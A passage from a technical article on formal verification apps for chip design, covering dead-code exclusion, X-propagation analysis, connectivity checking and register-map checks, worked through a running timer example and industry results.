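An exclusion can also be wrong when a team reuses a block with different settings. If the size of the timer's table were adjustable, a version with 16 entries would never need the clamp, so the app would correctly exclude it, but that exclusion would be wrong for the version with ten entries. CoverCheck analysed one setting at a time, and Burns and colleagues found running every combination by hand and sorting the results too cumbersome. Pooling the exclusions from all settings could introduce errors, and keeping only those common to every setting would leave some dead code in the figures. Mentor was looking into a fix but had not promised one.

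### Published results

Burns and colleagues report that finding the dead code in a small to medium block by hand usually took a week, and that CoverCheck generated the exclusions in minutes to hours. Their paper is undated, but it must be later than October 2012, when Mentor launched the tool according to Electronic Specifier's *Mentor Graphics announce New formal-based technologies in the Questa Verification Platform* (2012). It probably predates Siemens's 2017 acquisition of Mentor, since it doesn't mention Siemens. The footer of the slides reads 1 March 2022, but presentation software often updates that field automatically.

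Three companies have published full counts for CoverCheck. The Cypress figures come from Burns and colleagues and the others from Mentor Graphics' tutorial.

| Run | Points | Unreachable | Reachable | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress | 294,031 | 17,783 | 237,457 | 38,791 | 1 hour |
| Micron | 2,258 | 347 | 1,860 | 51 | Not given |
| Thales, low effort | 52,918 | 3,310 | 23,798 | 25,810 | 30 minutes |
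| Thales, high effort | 52,918 | 3,323 | 27,809 | 21,786 | 7 hours |

Between 6 and 15 percent of the points were unreachable. The undecided share varied much more, from 2 percent at Micron to almost half in Thales' quick run. Thales then ran the tool for 14 times as long and found 4,011 more reachable points but only 13 more unreachable ones, so the quick run was nearly as good for a team that only wants exclusions.

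At Cypress, CoverCheck settled 96 percent of the statements but only about half of the expressions, and it left 384 of the 388 state-machine states undecided. The AutoCheck run in the previous section also covered 388 states, so both runs were probably on the same block. AutoCheck reported no unreachable states there, but given how few CoverCheck could decide, AutoCheck may have only failed to find any, not proved that none exist.

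The time saved is harder to judge than the counts. The manual times at Cypress are the authors' estimates, and the week of manual work included asking the block's owner about the gaps, while the hour of tool time did not. Microsemi's engineers reported that a three-hour run saved about three weeks, but their design team still reviewed the list it produced.

Mentor Graphics estimates the time saved by multiplying the number of unreachable points by the time a person would need for each. Micron's 347 points at 15 minutes each come to about 87 hours. The formula assumes that nobody has to look at a point once the tool has proven it unreachable, and that a person without the tool would have to work out each point separately. For the timer's assignments, the formula gives a saving of 15 minutes for the working version and 105 minutes for the one with `en` tied to 0.

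There is better evidence that the proofs themselves are right. Mentor Graphics reports that engineers at Microsoft extracted one piece of code that the tool had marked as unreachable, simulated all of its roughly 64,000 cases and found that the tool was right. Excluding unreachable code raised coverage there from 87 to 97 percent.

Review becomes a serious problem on very large designs. One configuration of a Qualcomm signal processor has more than 200 million coverage points, according to SemiWiki's report on a talk by Qualcomm engineer Luv Sampat. The app may report millions of them as unreachable, and only a designer can tell whether each one is dead code, the result of an overly strong assumption, or part of a use the chip doesn't support. At Mentor Graphics' figure of 15 minutes per point, reviewing a million points would take one person about 125 working years. Engineers therefore resort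 to blanket exceptions, which undermine the analysis and may not carry over to the next version of the code.

Qualcomm and Synopsys responded with a method called Auto-Scale, which splits the job into small tasks and gives each one only the logic that can affect it. On a design with more than 50 million points, Auto-Scale left 900,000 uncovered, compared with 2.4 million for the standard method. The engineering team rejected the standard method's results as too noisy but accepted Auto-Scale's.

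## Tracking unknown values

Most of the findings in Cypress' AutoCheck run were starting values that the tool could not determine, which a simulator shows as X. Many unknown bits do no harm, because the chip overwrites them before it uses them. An app for unknown values, usually sold as X-propagation, looks for the ones that can change what the chip does.

### Where unknown values come from

A manufactured chip has no X. Every storage cell holds a 0 or a 1 as soon as it has power, and even a wire that nothing drives reads as one or the other. Sutherland, in *I’m Still In Love With My X!*, lists eleven causes of X in simulation. Five of them could affect the timer:

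| Cause | Example from the timer |
|---|---|
| Register without reset | `count`, until the first countdown starts |
| Input that nothing drives | `en`, if nobody connects it |
| Read outside an array | `period[12]` |
| Explicit X assignment | A default branch with `state <= 2'bxx` |
| Power returning after a shutdown | All 18 stored bits, until a reset or a new value |

Designers often leave the reset off a register on purpose. Registers without one are often much smaller, use less power and run faster, according to Siemens' *Reducing Area and Power Consumption while Increasing Performance with Formal-based ‘X’ Verification* (2020). In *The Dangers of Living with an X*, Turpin (2003) would allow this only for large data registers, where wiring up the reset adds too much overhead. In *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs*, Zhao, Yan and Feng of Broadcom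 want a reset on every register because they think the savings rarely justify the risk of a hidden bug.

A register with a reset can still start with an unknown value. Zhao and colleagues have seen this happen when a register resets only at a clock edge and its clock is not running during the reset. A register can also start with a known value and later load an unknown one from uninitialised logic, a case that *Reset and Initialization, the Good, the Bad and the Ugly* treats separately.

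An explicit X assignment, by contrast, marks a value the designer doesn't care about, so the synthesis tool can pick whichever bit saves gates. Turpin shows the danger with a small circuit that contains two such bits, which a synthesis tool can resolve in four ways. In simulation, the circuit's output changes as it should, but in two of the four possible chips it is stuck at 0. Tools that compare the RTL with the finished gates miss this difference in their usual settings because they accept any value where the RTL has an X.

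### Optimism and pessimism

Simulators process X by fixed rules, which can err in two directions. Turpin uses the term X-optimism for cases where simulation takes only one branch of an `if` or `case` statement although the chip could take another. If the condition of an `if` is X, a Verilog simulator runs the `else` branch. The result is usually an ordinary 0 or 1, and nothing in the waveform shows that it was a guess.

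X-pessimism is the opposite error, in which the simulator reports an X although the real value is fixed. For any bit `a`, the expression `a ^ a` (a XOR a) is 0, but if `a` is X, the simulator returns X because it has no record that both inputs are the same bit. Turpin uses this in a checker that detects an X by XORing a signal with itself.

Sutherland compares several ways to build the statement `if (sel) y = a; else y = b;`. With `sel` unknown, they give these values for `y`:

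| `a` | `b` | `if` statement | Multiplexer cell | NAND gates | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | X | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | X | X | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |

The `if` statement is optimistic when `a` and `b` differ, and the NAND version is pessimistic when both are 1. Sutherland defines optimism more broadly, as any conversion of an X into a 0 or 1. This includes harmless cases, such as an AND gate that correctly returns 0 because its other input is 0.

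Pessimism wastes engineers' time, but optimism hides bugs. In one of Sutherland's examples, a processor's program counter has an unconnected active-low load input. The simulator always takes the `else` branch, which adds 1 to the counter, as the designer wanted. On the chip, the input may read as 0, which makes the counter load an arbitrary address every cycle.

Engineers can avoid most X-optimism by simulating the gate-level netlist instead of the RTL. Zhao and colleagues say that this is too slow for more than a small part of a test suite, and that engineers must remove many pessimistic Xs before they can see any real ones.

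### The timer's counter

The timer as first written is safe because it sets `done` only if `state == RUN && count == 0`. While the timer is idle, `state == RUN` is 0, so the unknown `count` has no effect. The timer loads a proper delay into `count` as it enters RUN.

Now suppose that the designer wants to save a few gates and removes two checks. This version uses the clamped index from the discussion of array checks:

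```systemverilog
always @(posedge clk)                   // still no reset for count
  if (state == IDLE && en)              count <= period[idx];
  else if (state == RUN)                count <= count - 1;

always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)                              done <= 0;
  else if (count == 0)                  done <= 1;
  else if (clear_done)                  done <= 0;
```

The counter now wraps from 0 to 1,023 at the end of each run and stays there until the next start. The count is therefore zero only in the last cycle of a countdown, and checking the state as well looks unnecessary. (There is one rare exception, a reset that arrives just as the count goes from 1 to 0.)

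The reasoning fails at power-up. In simulation, `count` is X after the reset, so `count == 0` is also X. The simulator takes the `else` branch, `done` stays at 0, and ordinary tests pass. On a chip, `count` starts with a definite value. If that value is 0, the timer sets `done` one cycle after the reset, and the processor receives an interrupt from a timer that nobody started. With random starting bits, this would happen once in 1,024 power-ups, so rarely that a quick lab test could miss it.

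Engineers can look for such bugs by simulating with definite starting values. Turpin suggests running the tests once with every register at 1 and once with every register at 0. The run with zeros would expose the timer's bug, but neither run would expose it if the designer had compared `count` with 5. Random starting values help, although Zhao and colleagues point out that covering all combinations of just 32 unknown bits would take about 4 billion runs.

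### Comparing two copies of the design

An ordinary proof tool avoids optimism because it tries both 0 and 1 for every X. It would find the unwanted interrupt at once if given a property such as "`irq` is low until software starts the timer". But somebody has to write that property, and Zhao and colleagues note that a design's assertions seldom cover everything it does.

A more general requirement avoids this work. An output is free of X if it is the same for every input sequence and any two sets of starting values for the unknown registers. In symbols, where `i` is an input sequence, `u` and `v` are sets of starting values and `t` is a clock cycle after reset:

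```
for all i, u, v and t:   out(i, u, t) = out(i, v, t)
```

Nordstrom (2016), in *Comparing your design to itself*, explains how to check this with a tool that normally compares two versions of a design. The engineer gives it the same design twice. Both copies receive the same inputs, but the tool can choose different starting values for the unknown registers in each. For the timer, it then has to prove:

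```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  irq_a == irq_b);
```

On the version with fewer gates, the tool finds a counterexample in which `count` starts at 0 in copy A and at 5 in copy B. One cycle after the reset, `irq_a` is 1 and `irq_b` is 0.

The original timer passes with or without the clamped index. A proof by induction needs a helper property stating that both copies always have the same `state`, `en`, `sel` and `done`, and the same `count` whenever they are in RUN. This holds because both copies load the same table entry on the way into RUN and then count down together.

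Nordstrom also applies the method to other sources of X. When a design reads an array out of range or explicitly assigns X, the tool can pick a different value in each copy. The timer would therefore fail without the clamp, because software could write 12 to `sel`, and the copies would then load different delays and raise their interrupts at different times.

The comparison raises no false alarm over `a ^ a`, which is 0 in both copies. It checks only whether the chip's unknown bits can affect an output, not whether the output is right. The timer with `en` tied to 0 would pass because `irq` never rises in either copy.

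### Following X with two bits per signal

The other method keeps a single copy of the design and treats X as a third value. Since proof engines work with 0 and 1, a tool can represent each signal by two bits. One records whether the signal can be 0 and the other whether it can be 1:

| Value | Can be 0 | Can be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 |

The tool then replaces each gate with logic for the two bits. The output of an AND gate can be 1 only if both inputs can be 1, and it can be 0 if either input can be 0. An inverter swaps the two bits. The property for the interrupt becomes `!(irq_can0 && irq_can1)`, which an ordinary engine can prove or refute. YosysHQ's *xprop* describes an open-source conversion that encodes the same information slightly differently, with one bit for the value and another that marks it as X.

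With this method, every unknown register starts as X, so the tool doesn't have to consider pairs of starting values. However, the two bits describe each signal separately and don't record how signals relate to each other, which brings back X-pessimism and the false alarms it causes. For example, a circuit might XOR the current and previous values of a flip-flop that has no reset and inverts itself every cycle. After the first cycle, the result on a real chip is always 1, and two copies of the design would both produce 1, but three-valued analysis keeps reporting X.

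Tracking unknown values does not miss real differences as long as the tool considers both branches when a condition is unknown. A tool that copied the simulator's rule for `if` would also copy its optimism, and the faulty timer would pass. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* therefore departs from the SystemVerilog rules here and returns an X wherever the two branches disagree. OneSpin's *Power-up and potential instability analysis* lets users choose by setting the flag `no_X_optimism`.

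Vendors reveal little about which method their apps use. OneSpin is the clearest and names "4-state-logic formal analysis", where the fourth state stands for a disconnected wire. For its *Jasper XPROP App*, Cadence mentions only special engines that treat X correctly. *Methods, systems, and articles of manufacture for X-behavior verification* (Ip and Safe, 2019), a Cadence patent, gives the traditional property for a signal `s` as `~$isunknown(s)`, meaning "`s` is not X". This property makes sense only in a tool that has a value for X. Synopsys says that its app checks how Xs spread and traces them back to their source, but doesn't say how it does this. Nordstrom, who worked at Synopsys, runs the two-copy comparison in the company's equivalence-checking app instead. The public documents therefore tie the dedicated apps more closely to the three-valued method, although Cadence and Synopsys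 could be using either.

### Choosing the points to check

Checking every signal for X would produce many reports about registers that have not yet received their first value. The Jasper app that Zhao and colleagues used selects clocks, resets, output ports and the conditions of `if` and `case` statements to check. An X on a condition is a good sign of optimism, because the simulator has chosen a branch there. OneSpin's app instead starts from the X sources, writes an assertion for each register that a source affects, and then moves on to the signals connected to that register.

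For the original timer with the clamp, these checks would give the following results:

| Point | Can it be X? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `if (en)` | No | The reset sets `en` to 0 |
| `if (count == 0)` | Yes | `count` is unknown before the first countdown |
| `irq` | No | `done` has a reset and depends on `count` only in RUN |
| Data that software reads | Yes | Software can read COUNT before the first countdown |

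The X on `count == 0` is harmless because the state machine uses it only in RUN. An app can detect this automatically. Ip and Safe describe a "harmless condition", under which an X on a signal has no effect on anything the signal drives, and show how a tool can extract it from the surrounding logic. Here the harmless condition is `state != RUN`. The two-copy method does not need it, since an X that never reaches an output does not affect the comparison.

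The X on the data that software reads is harder to judge. The timer sends this data over a bus to the rest of the chip, which looks at the bus only during a read. At other times, the bus can carry anything without harm. Turpin proposed a standard checker for such cases, with a qualifier that says when the value matters. As an assertion, it looks like this:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
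  read |-> !$isunknown(read_data));
```

The app can't derive this qualifier from the timer's code, because the logic that uses the data lies outside the timer. Ip and Safe list two ways to get the condition under which an X on an output is harmless. A user can supply it, or the tool can guess it by matching signal names, such as `read` with `read_data`, though a wrong guess could hide a real X.

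Even with the qualifier, the timer fails if software reads COUNT before the first run. The register table gives COUNT no reset value, so the designer may never have promised a meaningful number that early. Or the missing reset may be an oversight, and a driver may read COUNT to check whether the timer is busy. Someone who knows the software has to decide whether to add a reset or record a waiver.

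Engineers also have to describe the design's environment. Siemens' app needs the initialisation sequence in addition to the RTL. Zhao and colleagues specified the clocks, resets and X sources, and replaced blocks that the tool could not read, such as memory models, with black boxes. By default, they assumed that a black box never produces an X. If a memory's output is unknown while the memory is not selected, they recommend specifying this explicitly. Otherwise, the app will not look for Xs from that memory.

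### ASSERT_KNOWN in OpenTitan

Designers can also choose the points by hand. In OpenTitan, they use a macro called `ASSERT_KNOWN`, which requires a signal to have a value other than X after reset. It takes a name for the assertion and the signal, and optionally a clock and a reset. For the timer, a designer would write:

```systemverilog
`ASSERT_KNOWN(IrqKnown_A, irq)
```

The designer doesn't need to know anything about timers to use the macro, only that an X on `irq` would cause harm. But the macro exposes the bug only in a tool that tracks X as a separate value and considers both branches. In simulation, the faulty timer passes because optimism turns the unknown `done` into a 0 before it reaches `irq`. A proof tool that models only 0 and 1 also reports a pass, since no signal in it can be X.

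### Results from users

Dehbashi, Tille and colleagues give the most detailed counts in *Automated Formal Verification of X Propagation with Respect to Testability Issues*, for which they checked four circuits from the chip maker Infineon. They focused on the factory test, in which a tester shifts patterns through the chip's flip-flops and the chip condenses the responses into a signature. A single X can make that signature useless. Their program took lists of X sources and flip-flops, wrote the constraints and assertions, and passed them to an older Cadence tool that used three-valued logic.

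| Circuit | Gates | X sources | Flip-flops checked | Free of X | X can arrive | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,462 | 1 | 248 | 16 | 0 | 232 |
| 2 | 6,892 | 3 | 407 | 32 | 0 | 375 |
| 3 | 12,912 | 3 | 789 | 0 | 166 | 623 |
| 4 | 221,671 | 43 | 189 | 2 | 0 | 187 |

The properties were easy to generate automatically, but the tool could not decide many of them. It left 87 percent of the assertions undecided, though longer runs might have decided more, since the time limit per assertion was 10 seconds on the two smallest circuits and 300 seconds on the largest. The tool did better when Dehbashi and colleagues checked the output ports of the three smaller circuits. It proved 308 of the 659 ports free of X, found 22 that an X could reach and left the other half undecided.

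Proofs run faster when a design contains fewer Xs. Turpin reports that engineers at ARM removed more than 5,500 explicit Xs from a processor core, and an automatic search for dead code that had taken a weekend then finished in under two hours.

Zhao and colleagues describe two bugs at Broadcom. One, caught before manufacture, was in a four-core processor's power controller, which the team had already simulated extensively with random inputs. A formal analysis of the reset found four flip-flops that were still unknown in the first cycle after reset. One of them looked suspicious, so the engineers set up the X-propagation app in a few minutes, and it quickly reported several failures, all due to that flip-flop. In simulation, the controller's state machine always waited in its power-on state for that cycle, but on the chip it could have left that state early.

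They found the other bug only after the chip came back from the factory. An audio block had gained a seventeenth channel, number 16, and the system hung whenever anyone used it. A gate-level simulation reproduced the fault after months of testing and several failed explanations. The channel number could reach 17, one past the end of a 17-bit list of requests. The simulator read an X from the list and optimistically returned the state machine to idle, whereas the chip could continue as if the request were real.

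Afterwards, the engineers tried the X-propagation app on the one module that contained the error. It found many failures, all caused by the same bad index. Since changing the chip would have been expensive, they disabled the channel in software, added assumptions describing the workaround, and proved that no X could reach any point the app had chosen.

Zhao and colleagues say they picked the module because they already knew where the bug was. When they ran the app on the whole audio block with a two-hour limit, it reported no failures, only proofs that held for a limited number of cycles. The automatic array check quickly found the bad index in the same block. They therefore advise engineers to run the quick checks for X sources first, and to use the X-propagation app only on modules where unknown values remain.

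## Checking wiring against a connection table

A connectivity app compares the RTL with a connection table. It can find mistakes that none of the checks described so far would detect, such as a timer interrupt connected to input 6 of the interrupt controller instead of input 5.

Before engineers had such apps, they checked connections in simulation. *Connecting the Dots* describes testbench code that forced a value at one end of a connection and observed the other end. Engineers added this code one connection at a time and ran the tests very late, so they often had to patch errors in a nearly finished design. The tests could also give misleading results. Ranerup and Handover point out in *Using Formal Verification to Exhaustively Verify SoC Assemblies* that two unconnected signals can change at the same moment, because other signals may be involved.

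### From a row to a property

Burns and colleagues show the table format that Cypress used. Besides the source, destination and condition, each row gives the type of connection and the delay in clock cycles. The timer's row would look like this:

```
type,src,dest,cond,delay
cond,irq,intc_in[5],!test_mode,0
```

In a real table, the names would include the path through the design, such as `chip.timer.irq`. A script copies the entries into a ready-made checker that asserts `cond |-> src == dest`. For the timer, this gives the property from the first section, `!test_mode |-> (intc_in[5] == irq)`.

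Suppose the chip contains this multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of its inputs:

```systemverilog
assign intc_in[5] = test_mode ? test_irq : irq;
```

The property holds because the multiplexer passes `irq` whenever test mode is off. If the designer had swapped the last two names, the tool would find a one-cycle counterexample with `test_mode` at 0, `irq` at 1 and `test_irq` at 0.

Some connections also take time. If the controller is far from the timer, the designer may put two flip-flops after the multiplexer, so that the signal arrives two cycles later. Ikram, DErrico and colleagues, in *Connectivity and Beyond*, a talk by engineers from the chip maker Marvell and from Synopsys, give a template for such rows. Filled in for the timer, it reads:

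```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  (!test_mode)[*3] |-> intc_in[5] == $past(irq, 2));
```

`$past(irq, 2)` is the value of `irq` two cycles earlier, and `[*3]` means test mode has been off for three cycles in a row, including the current one. Without this hold time, the tool would report a false failure just after test mode ends, when input 5 still shows test values that passed the multiplexer two cycles earlier. If the designer had used one flip-flop or three, the property would fail as soon as `irq` changed.

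An equality check doesn't work for every connection. A block's reset often has several sources, such as an input pin and a software command, so it can't equal any one of them all the time. Ranerup and Handover write a separate property for each source, which requires the block to be in reset whenever that source is active. A block stuck in reset would satisfy all these properties, so showing that the reset can end requires a cover point.

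### Structural and functional connections

*ConnChecker* (Do, Nguyen and Luu, 2026) uses two definitions from Cadence's connectivity app. A structural connection exists if the RTL contains a path from source to destination, even if no signal can get through. A functional connection is a structural connection whose source can influence the destination, given the logic on the path and the tool's assumptions.

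The table's property is stricter than either, because it requires the destination to equal the source whenever the condition holds:

| Wiring of the timer's interrupt | Structural connection to input 5 | Functional connection to input 5 | Table's property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the multiplexer, as intended | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Through an AND gate whose other input is always 0 | Yes | No | Fails |
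| Through an inverter | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| To input 6 instead | No | No | Fails |

ConnChecker, a program by Do and colleagues, uses the definitions to sort failures. It first uses Cadence's tool to look for a functional path. If there is one, the cause of the failure may be a bug in the RTL, a missing assumption or a mistake in the table. If the path is only structural, something blocks it, perhaps disabled logic or an assumption that is too strong. If there is no path at all, the program traces back from the destination to undriven signals, where the break may be.

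When a failed connection has a path, the program splits the path into segments and checks each one separately. In the trial on an Infineon automotive microcontroller, the longest paths had 47 segments. Finding the cause of a failure on these paths took about 5 to 8 minutes, compared with 23 to 30 minutes by hand. A person still has to decide whether the table or the RTL is wrong. If someone had typed 6 instead of 5 in the timer's row, the check would fail even though the RTL was correct.

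### Why the check works on whole chips

A complete chip normally stores too many bits for a proof tool to handle, but a wiring check doesn't need most of them. The property for the timer involves two ends of a wire and the multiplexer between them, so the tool can ignore the processor, the memories and even the timer's countdown.

It does this partly by black-boxing, which means treating a block as empty and letting its outputs take any value in any cycle. With the timer black-boxed, `irq` becomes a free input, and the property depends on only three bits: `test_mode`, `test_irq` and `irq`. Test mode is off in four of their eight combinations, and input 5 equals `irq` in all four. The wire has no memory, so this proves the property for every cycle without a search from reset. With the two flip-flops in the path, the tool has to consider three cycles instead of one.

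Conditions also save work. One Cypress row requires an output to match its source when `mux1.sel==1`. The tool can check this without working out how software sets `mux1.sel`, whereas a simulation would have to run the whole setup sequence first. But if a fault in the chip keeps `mux1.sel` at 0, the property passes vacuously, and again only a cover point would reveal this.

Black-boxing allows more behaviour than the real chip has, so Ranerup and Handover warn of false failures but see no risk of false proofs. A false failure could occur on the timer if a test controller switched the multiplexer with its own signal, `test_sel`, which it raises only in test mode. With the controller black-boxed, the tool could raise `test_sel` at any time and send the wrong value to input 5. The engineer would then have to remove the black box from the controller or add an assumption about `test_sel`.

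Their claim about false proofs is right for assertions but not for cover points, which they also need. An equality can pass because both ends of the connection never change. In the chip with the timer's `en` tied to 0, for example, `irq` and input 5 both stay at 0 and the property holds. Ranerup and Handover call this kind of error common and add cover points that require the destination to rise and fall. For the timer, the first of these would be:

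```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk)
  !test_mode && $stable(test_mode) && $rose(intc_in[5]));
```

The `$stable` term matters most for the matching cover point on a falling signal, because even with `irq` stuck at 0, input 5 can fall when test mode ends if the test signal was 1.

If the tool analyses the timer's code, it can prove that input 5 never rises, which shows that the timer is disabled. If the engineer has black-boxed the timer to save time on the wiring proof, the tool can set `irq` to any value, so it reports that it reached the cover point and the disabled timer goes unnoticed.

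Several sources confirm that the check can run on full chips. *Formal Verification of Connections at SoC Level* describes using Synopsys' app to prove reset and pin connections without the months of manual simplification that such proofs had needed before. Siemens' *Using formal verification to check SoC connectivity correctness* adds that the state space becomes manageable only "with some assumptions". *Connectivity Checking Is A Perfect Fit For Formal Verification*, a tool vendor's article in Semiconductor Engineering, says the largest chips have more than a million complex connections but reports no run of that size.

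Ikram and colleagues report in their talk that Synopsys' app checked 641 connections in one part of a Marvell chip in 16 minutes and 670 in another in 9 minutes. A third part had only 247 connections but took three hours and 59 GB of memory, and the app did not converge on a fourth, which had 2,400. They do not explain the difference, but the logic around the paths probably matters more than the number of connections.

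### Results at Cypress and ST-Ericsson

Cypress applied the check to a block with programmable routing, in which control bits decide which input reaches which output. Burns and colleagues give figures for four runs:

| Run | Inputs | Outputs | Control bits | Table rows | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 408 | 308 | 962 | 5,266 each | 2 minutes each |
| 3 and 4 | 312 | 256 | 786 | 5,127 each | 2 minutes each |

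Each output has 17 to 20 rows on average, presumably because it can take its value from many places. The runs took 8 minutes in total, but verifying the routing took the team a week, so most of that time must have gone into other work, such as preparing the table and examining failures. Burns and colleagues estimate that exhaustive simulation would have taken over four person-weeks more. They also found one major bug that simulation would probably have missed, though they don't describe it. They advise other teams to generate the table automatically, because the savings depend on it, and to start from a good specification of the connections.

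ST-Ericsson, a maker of phone chips, used the method on a modem with about 50 blocks, 400 memories and 200 clocks. For two subsystems, scripts generated about 11,600 assertions that needed no editing and 1,100 that engineers had to correct by hand because the specifications lacked information or had too many special cases. Engineers also wrote 205 constraints. Writing the properties had previously taken several person-months, whereas the scripts produced hundreds in a few seconds. That comparison excludes the work of writing the specifications.

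The team, who were not experts in formal methods, could run the complete set overnight. They found about 100 bugs in a new design and 40 in a later project with the same structure but upgraded functions. Ranerup and Handover don't say how many of these were wrong wires and how many were problems with a block's interface. The team also checked far more than they had planned, so they could not compare the effort directly with simulation.

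At ST-Ericsson, one subsystem had 3,500 connections in a spreadsheet, and scripts generated both the RTL wiring and the properties from it. Marvell's designers describe connections in text files, and other tools use these to generate the outer shells of the RTL blocks and the connection table. If the spreadsheet wrongly sends the timer's interrupt to input 6, the chip will have that wire, the property will require it, and the proof will pass.

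Ranerup and Handover argue that the check is still worth running. The script that generates the wiring may have bugs, errors can arise where one generated subsystem contains another, and engineers sometimes change the RTL late without updating the spreadsheet. These are good reasons to compare the finished chip with the spreadsheet, but somebody still has to check the spreadsheet itself.

### OpenTitan's connection tables

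Most companies keep their tables private, but OpenTitan publishes 26. The accompanying test plan from lowRISC, the non-profit company behind the project, lists more than 250 tests. The tests cover clocks, resets, power signals, debug ports and the signals that control the chip's life cycle, which determine, for example, whether the processor may run.

The plan has no row like the timer's. For the interrupt controller, it lists only the clock and the reset, and no test checks an interrupt line. OpenTitan reserves the formal check for signals that its functional simulation leaves out, so the team probably relies on simulated software to test interrupts. Such a test would expose a miswired timer, because a program waiting for interrupt 5 would hang if the timer were wired to input 6. A full pass of the formal check therefore means only that the connections someone chose to put in the table are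 right.

The test plan also shows how easily errors get into repetitive lists. One entry describes a connection from a signal on the reset manager to itself. Another gives a serial interface's reset as the source for a clock manager input, although the test's name refers to a different reset. Both look like copying errors in the descriptions, and they don't show that any row in the tables is wrong.

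Engineers would usually find the same mistake in a table row. Ranerup and Handover note that a property naming the wrong signal normally fails, and an engineer then corrects it. The mistake would go unnoticed only if the RTL contained it too, so it helps if different people, working from different documents, write the table and the wiring.

### Extracting the table from a finished design

Semiconductor Engineering's *Scaling Formal Connectivity Checking To Multi-Billion-Gate SoCs With Specification Automation* calls writing the table "time-consuming, error-prone". Reverse connectivity avoids this work by having the app trace the connections in an existing design and write the table itself. Cadence's *Jasper CONN App* recommends doing this with a "known-good" design. Engineers can then use the table to check later revisions and derived chips.

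The app needs the depth of the path, which varies between designs, and extracting a full path takes much longer than extracting a single segment. Do and colleagues therefore apply the app only to failed segments, where the depth is always one. They also expect users to validate the extracted connections or compare them with the specification.

That comparison matters because the extracted table has the design as its source of intent. It describes how someone wired the chip, whether or not they wired it correctly. Suppose an engineer extracts the timer's row from one version of the chip and uses it to check the next:

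| First version | Next version | Result with a handwritten row for input 5 | Result with the extracted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 5 | Input 6, by mistake | Fails | Fails |
| Input 6, by mistake | Input 6, unchanged | Fails | Passes |
| Input 6, by mistake | Input 5, corrected | Passes | Fails |

The extracted row is as good as the handwritten one at finding a new mistake. But if the first version already contains the mistake, the extracted row lists the wrong connection as correct, and the check fails when somebody fixes the wire. An engineer who trusts the table might then undo the repair.

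How far to trust an extracted table depends on the team's evidence that the design is correct. If the chip has been on sale for years and its drivers use the timer every day, the timer's interrupt almost certainly goes to the right input. That record is much weaker evidence for a wire that matters only in a rare test mode. Reviewing the extracted rows before using them is probably quicker than writing them, but the engineer still needs to know where each wire should go.

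### Wires that no row lists

A correct table can still be incomplete. Suppose the designer connects `irq` to input 5 as intended and also, by accident, to input 7. Whenever the timer finishes, the processor receives a second interrupt. The timer's row passes because the connection to input 5 is right. If another device uses input 7, that device's row will fail. If none does, the table may have no row for input 7, and the check will then miss the extra connection.

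Listing unused ports closes this gap. ST-Ericsson's spreadsheet lists which ports should stay unconnected and which should have a constant value. A row specifying that input 7 must be 0 would expose the extra wire the first time `irq` rises. Engineers can also check that a path does not exist. At Marvell, Ikram and colleagues used a security app to check that the chip's debug port can't influence its cold reset, but somebody had to think of this case and specify it.

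Marvell also looked for missing rows by putting deliberate faults into the top-level wiring. A program forced connections to 0 or 1, or inverted them, and the team checked whether the table's properties detected each change. In one module, the properties detected 240 of 243 faults. The other three affected one clock signal that was in the RTL but not in the table, so the team added a row for it.

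The slides' claim that this method "ensures completeness" goes too far. The method can reveal that no row covers the timer's extra wire to input 7, but an engineer then has to decide whether to remove the wire or add a row. Adding a row without checking what the wire is for would copy the error into the table, as reverse connectivity does. The method also can't detect a needed connection that is missing from both the RTL and the table, because there is no wire in which to insert a fault.

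Even a complete table covers only the wires between blocks, so the check can pass when a block drives the wrong value onto a correctly connected wire. The version of the timer with the `done` branches in the wrong order can lose its interrupt, but the wiring check still passes because input 5 equals `irq` in every cycle.

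## Checking registers against a register map

Unlike a wiring check, a register app tests behavior inside the timer, checking that every read and write to its software-accessible registers has the effect given in the register map. Registers are simple to build, but errors in them cause serious problems. Elaydi and Barandiaran, in *Leveraging Formal to Verify SoC Register Map*, note that engineers typically can't fix such errors in software, because software needs the registers to reach the hardware.

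### Register maps and their formats

The simplest machine-readable map is a CSV file, with one row for each field. The timer's could look like this:

```
register,address,field,offset,width,access,reset
CTRL,0x0,en,0,1,RW,0
CTRL,0x0,sel,1,4,RW,0
STATUS,0x4,done,0,1,W1C,0
COUNT,0x8,count,0,10,RO,
```

The offset is the position of the field's lowest bit. RW means software can read and write the field, and RO means software can only read it. W1C stands for "write 1 to clear". Writing 1 clears the bit, and writing 0 leaves it unchanged. Other common rules include write-1-to-set and read-to-clear, which clears a register as soon as software reads it. The last entry for COUNT is blank because the counter has no reset.

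Cypress used a longer version of this format with 17 columns, which scripts filled from an internal database. IP-XACT holds the same kind of information in XML, along with a block's ports and interfaces. A third format, SystemRDL, is a small language that the industry body Accellera standardised in Accellera's *SystemRDL 2.0* (2018). In SystemRDL, the STATUS register could read:

```
reg {
  field { sw = rw; woclr; hwset; precedence = hw; } done = 0;
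} STATUS @ 0x4;
```

Here `woclr` is the write-1-to-clear rule, and `hwset` gives the hardware an input that sets the bit. According to SystemRDL Compiler's *SystemRDL Property Reference*, `precedence` determines whether hardware or software has priority when they conflict. None of Cypress' 17 columns records this priority. SystemRDL also has the settings `donttest` and `dontcompare`, which exempt a field from certain tests.

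Even with a standard format, two tools can interpret the same register map differently where the standard is ambiguous. SystemRDL Compiler's *SystemRDL Spec Errata* lists ambiguities and contradictions in the SystemRDL standard and the interpretation this open-source tool uses for each. In one case, a rule forbids an access width greater than the register's own width, but an example in the standard gives a 32-bit register an access width of 64.

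### From a row to properties

The app needs a little more than the map. At Cypress, engineers also wrote a control file that identified the bus signals and gave a pattern for finding each field in the RTL. With that information, an app can write properties such as these for the timer:

```systemverilog
// CTRL: value after reset
$fell(rst) |-> (en == 0 && sel == 0)

// CTRL: a write stores the new value
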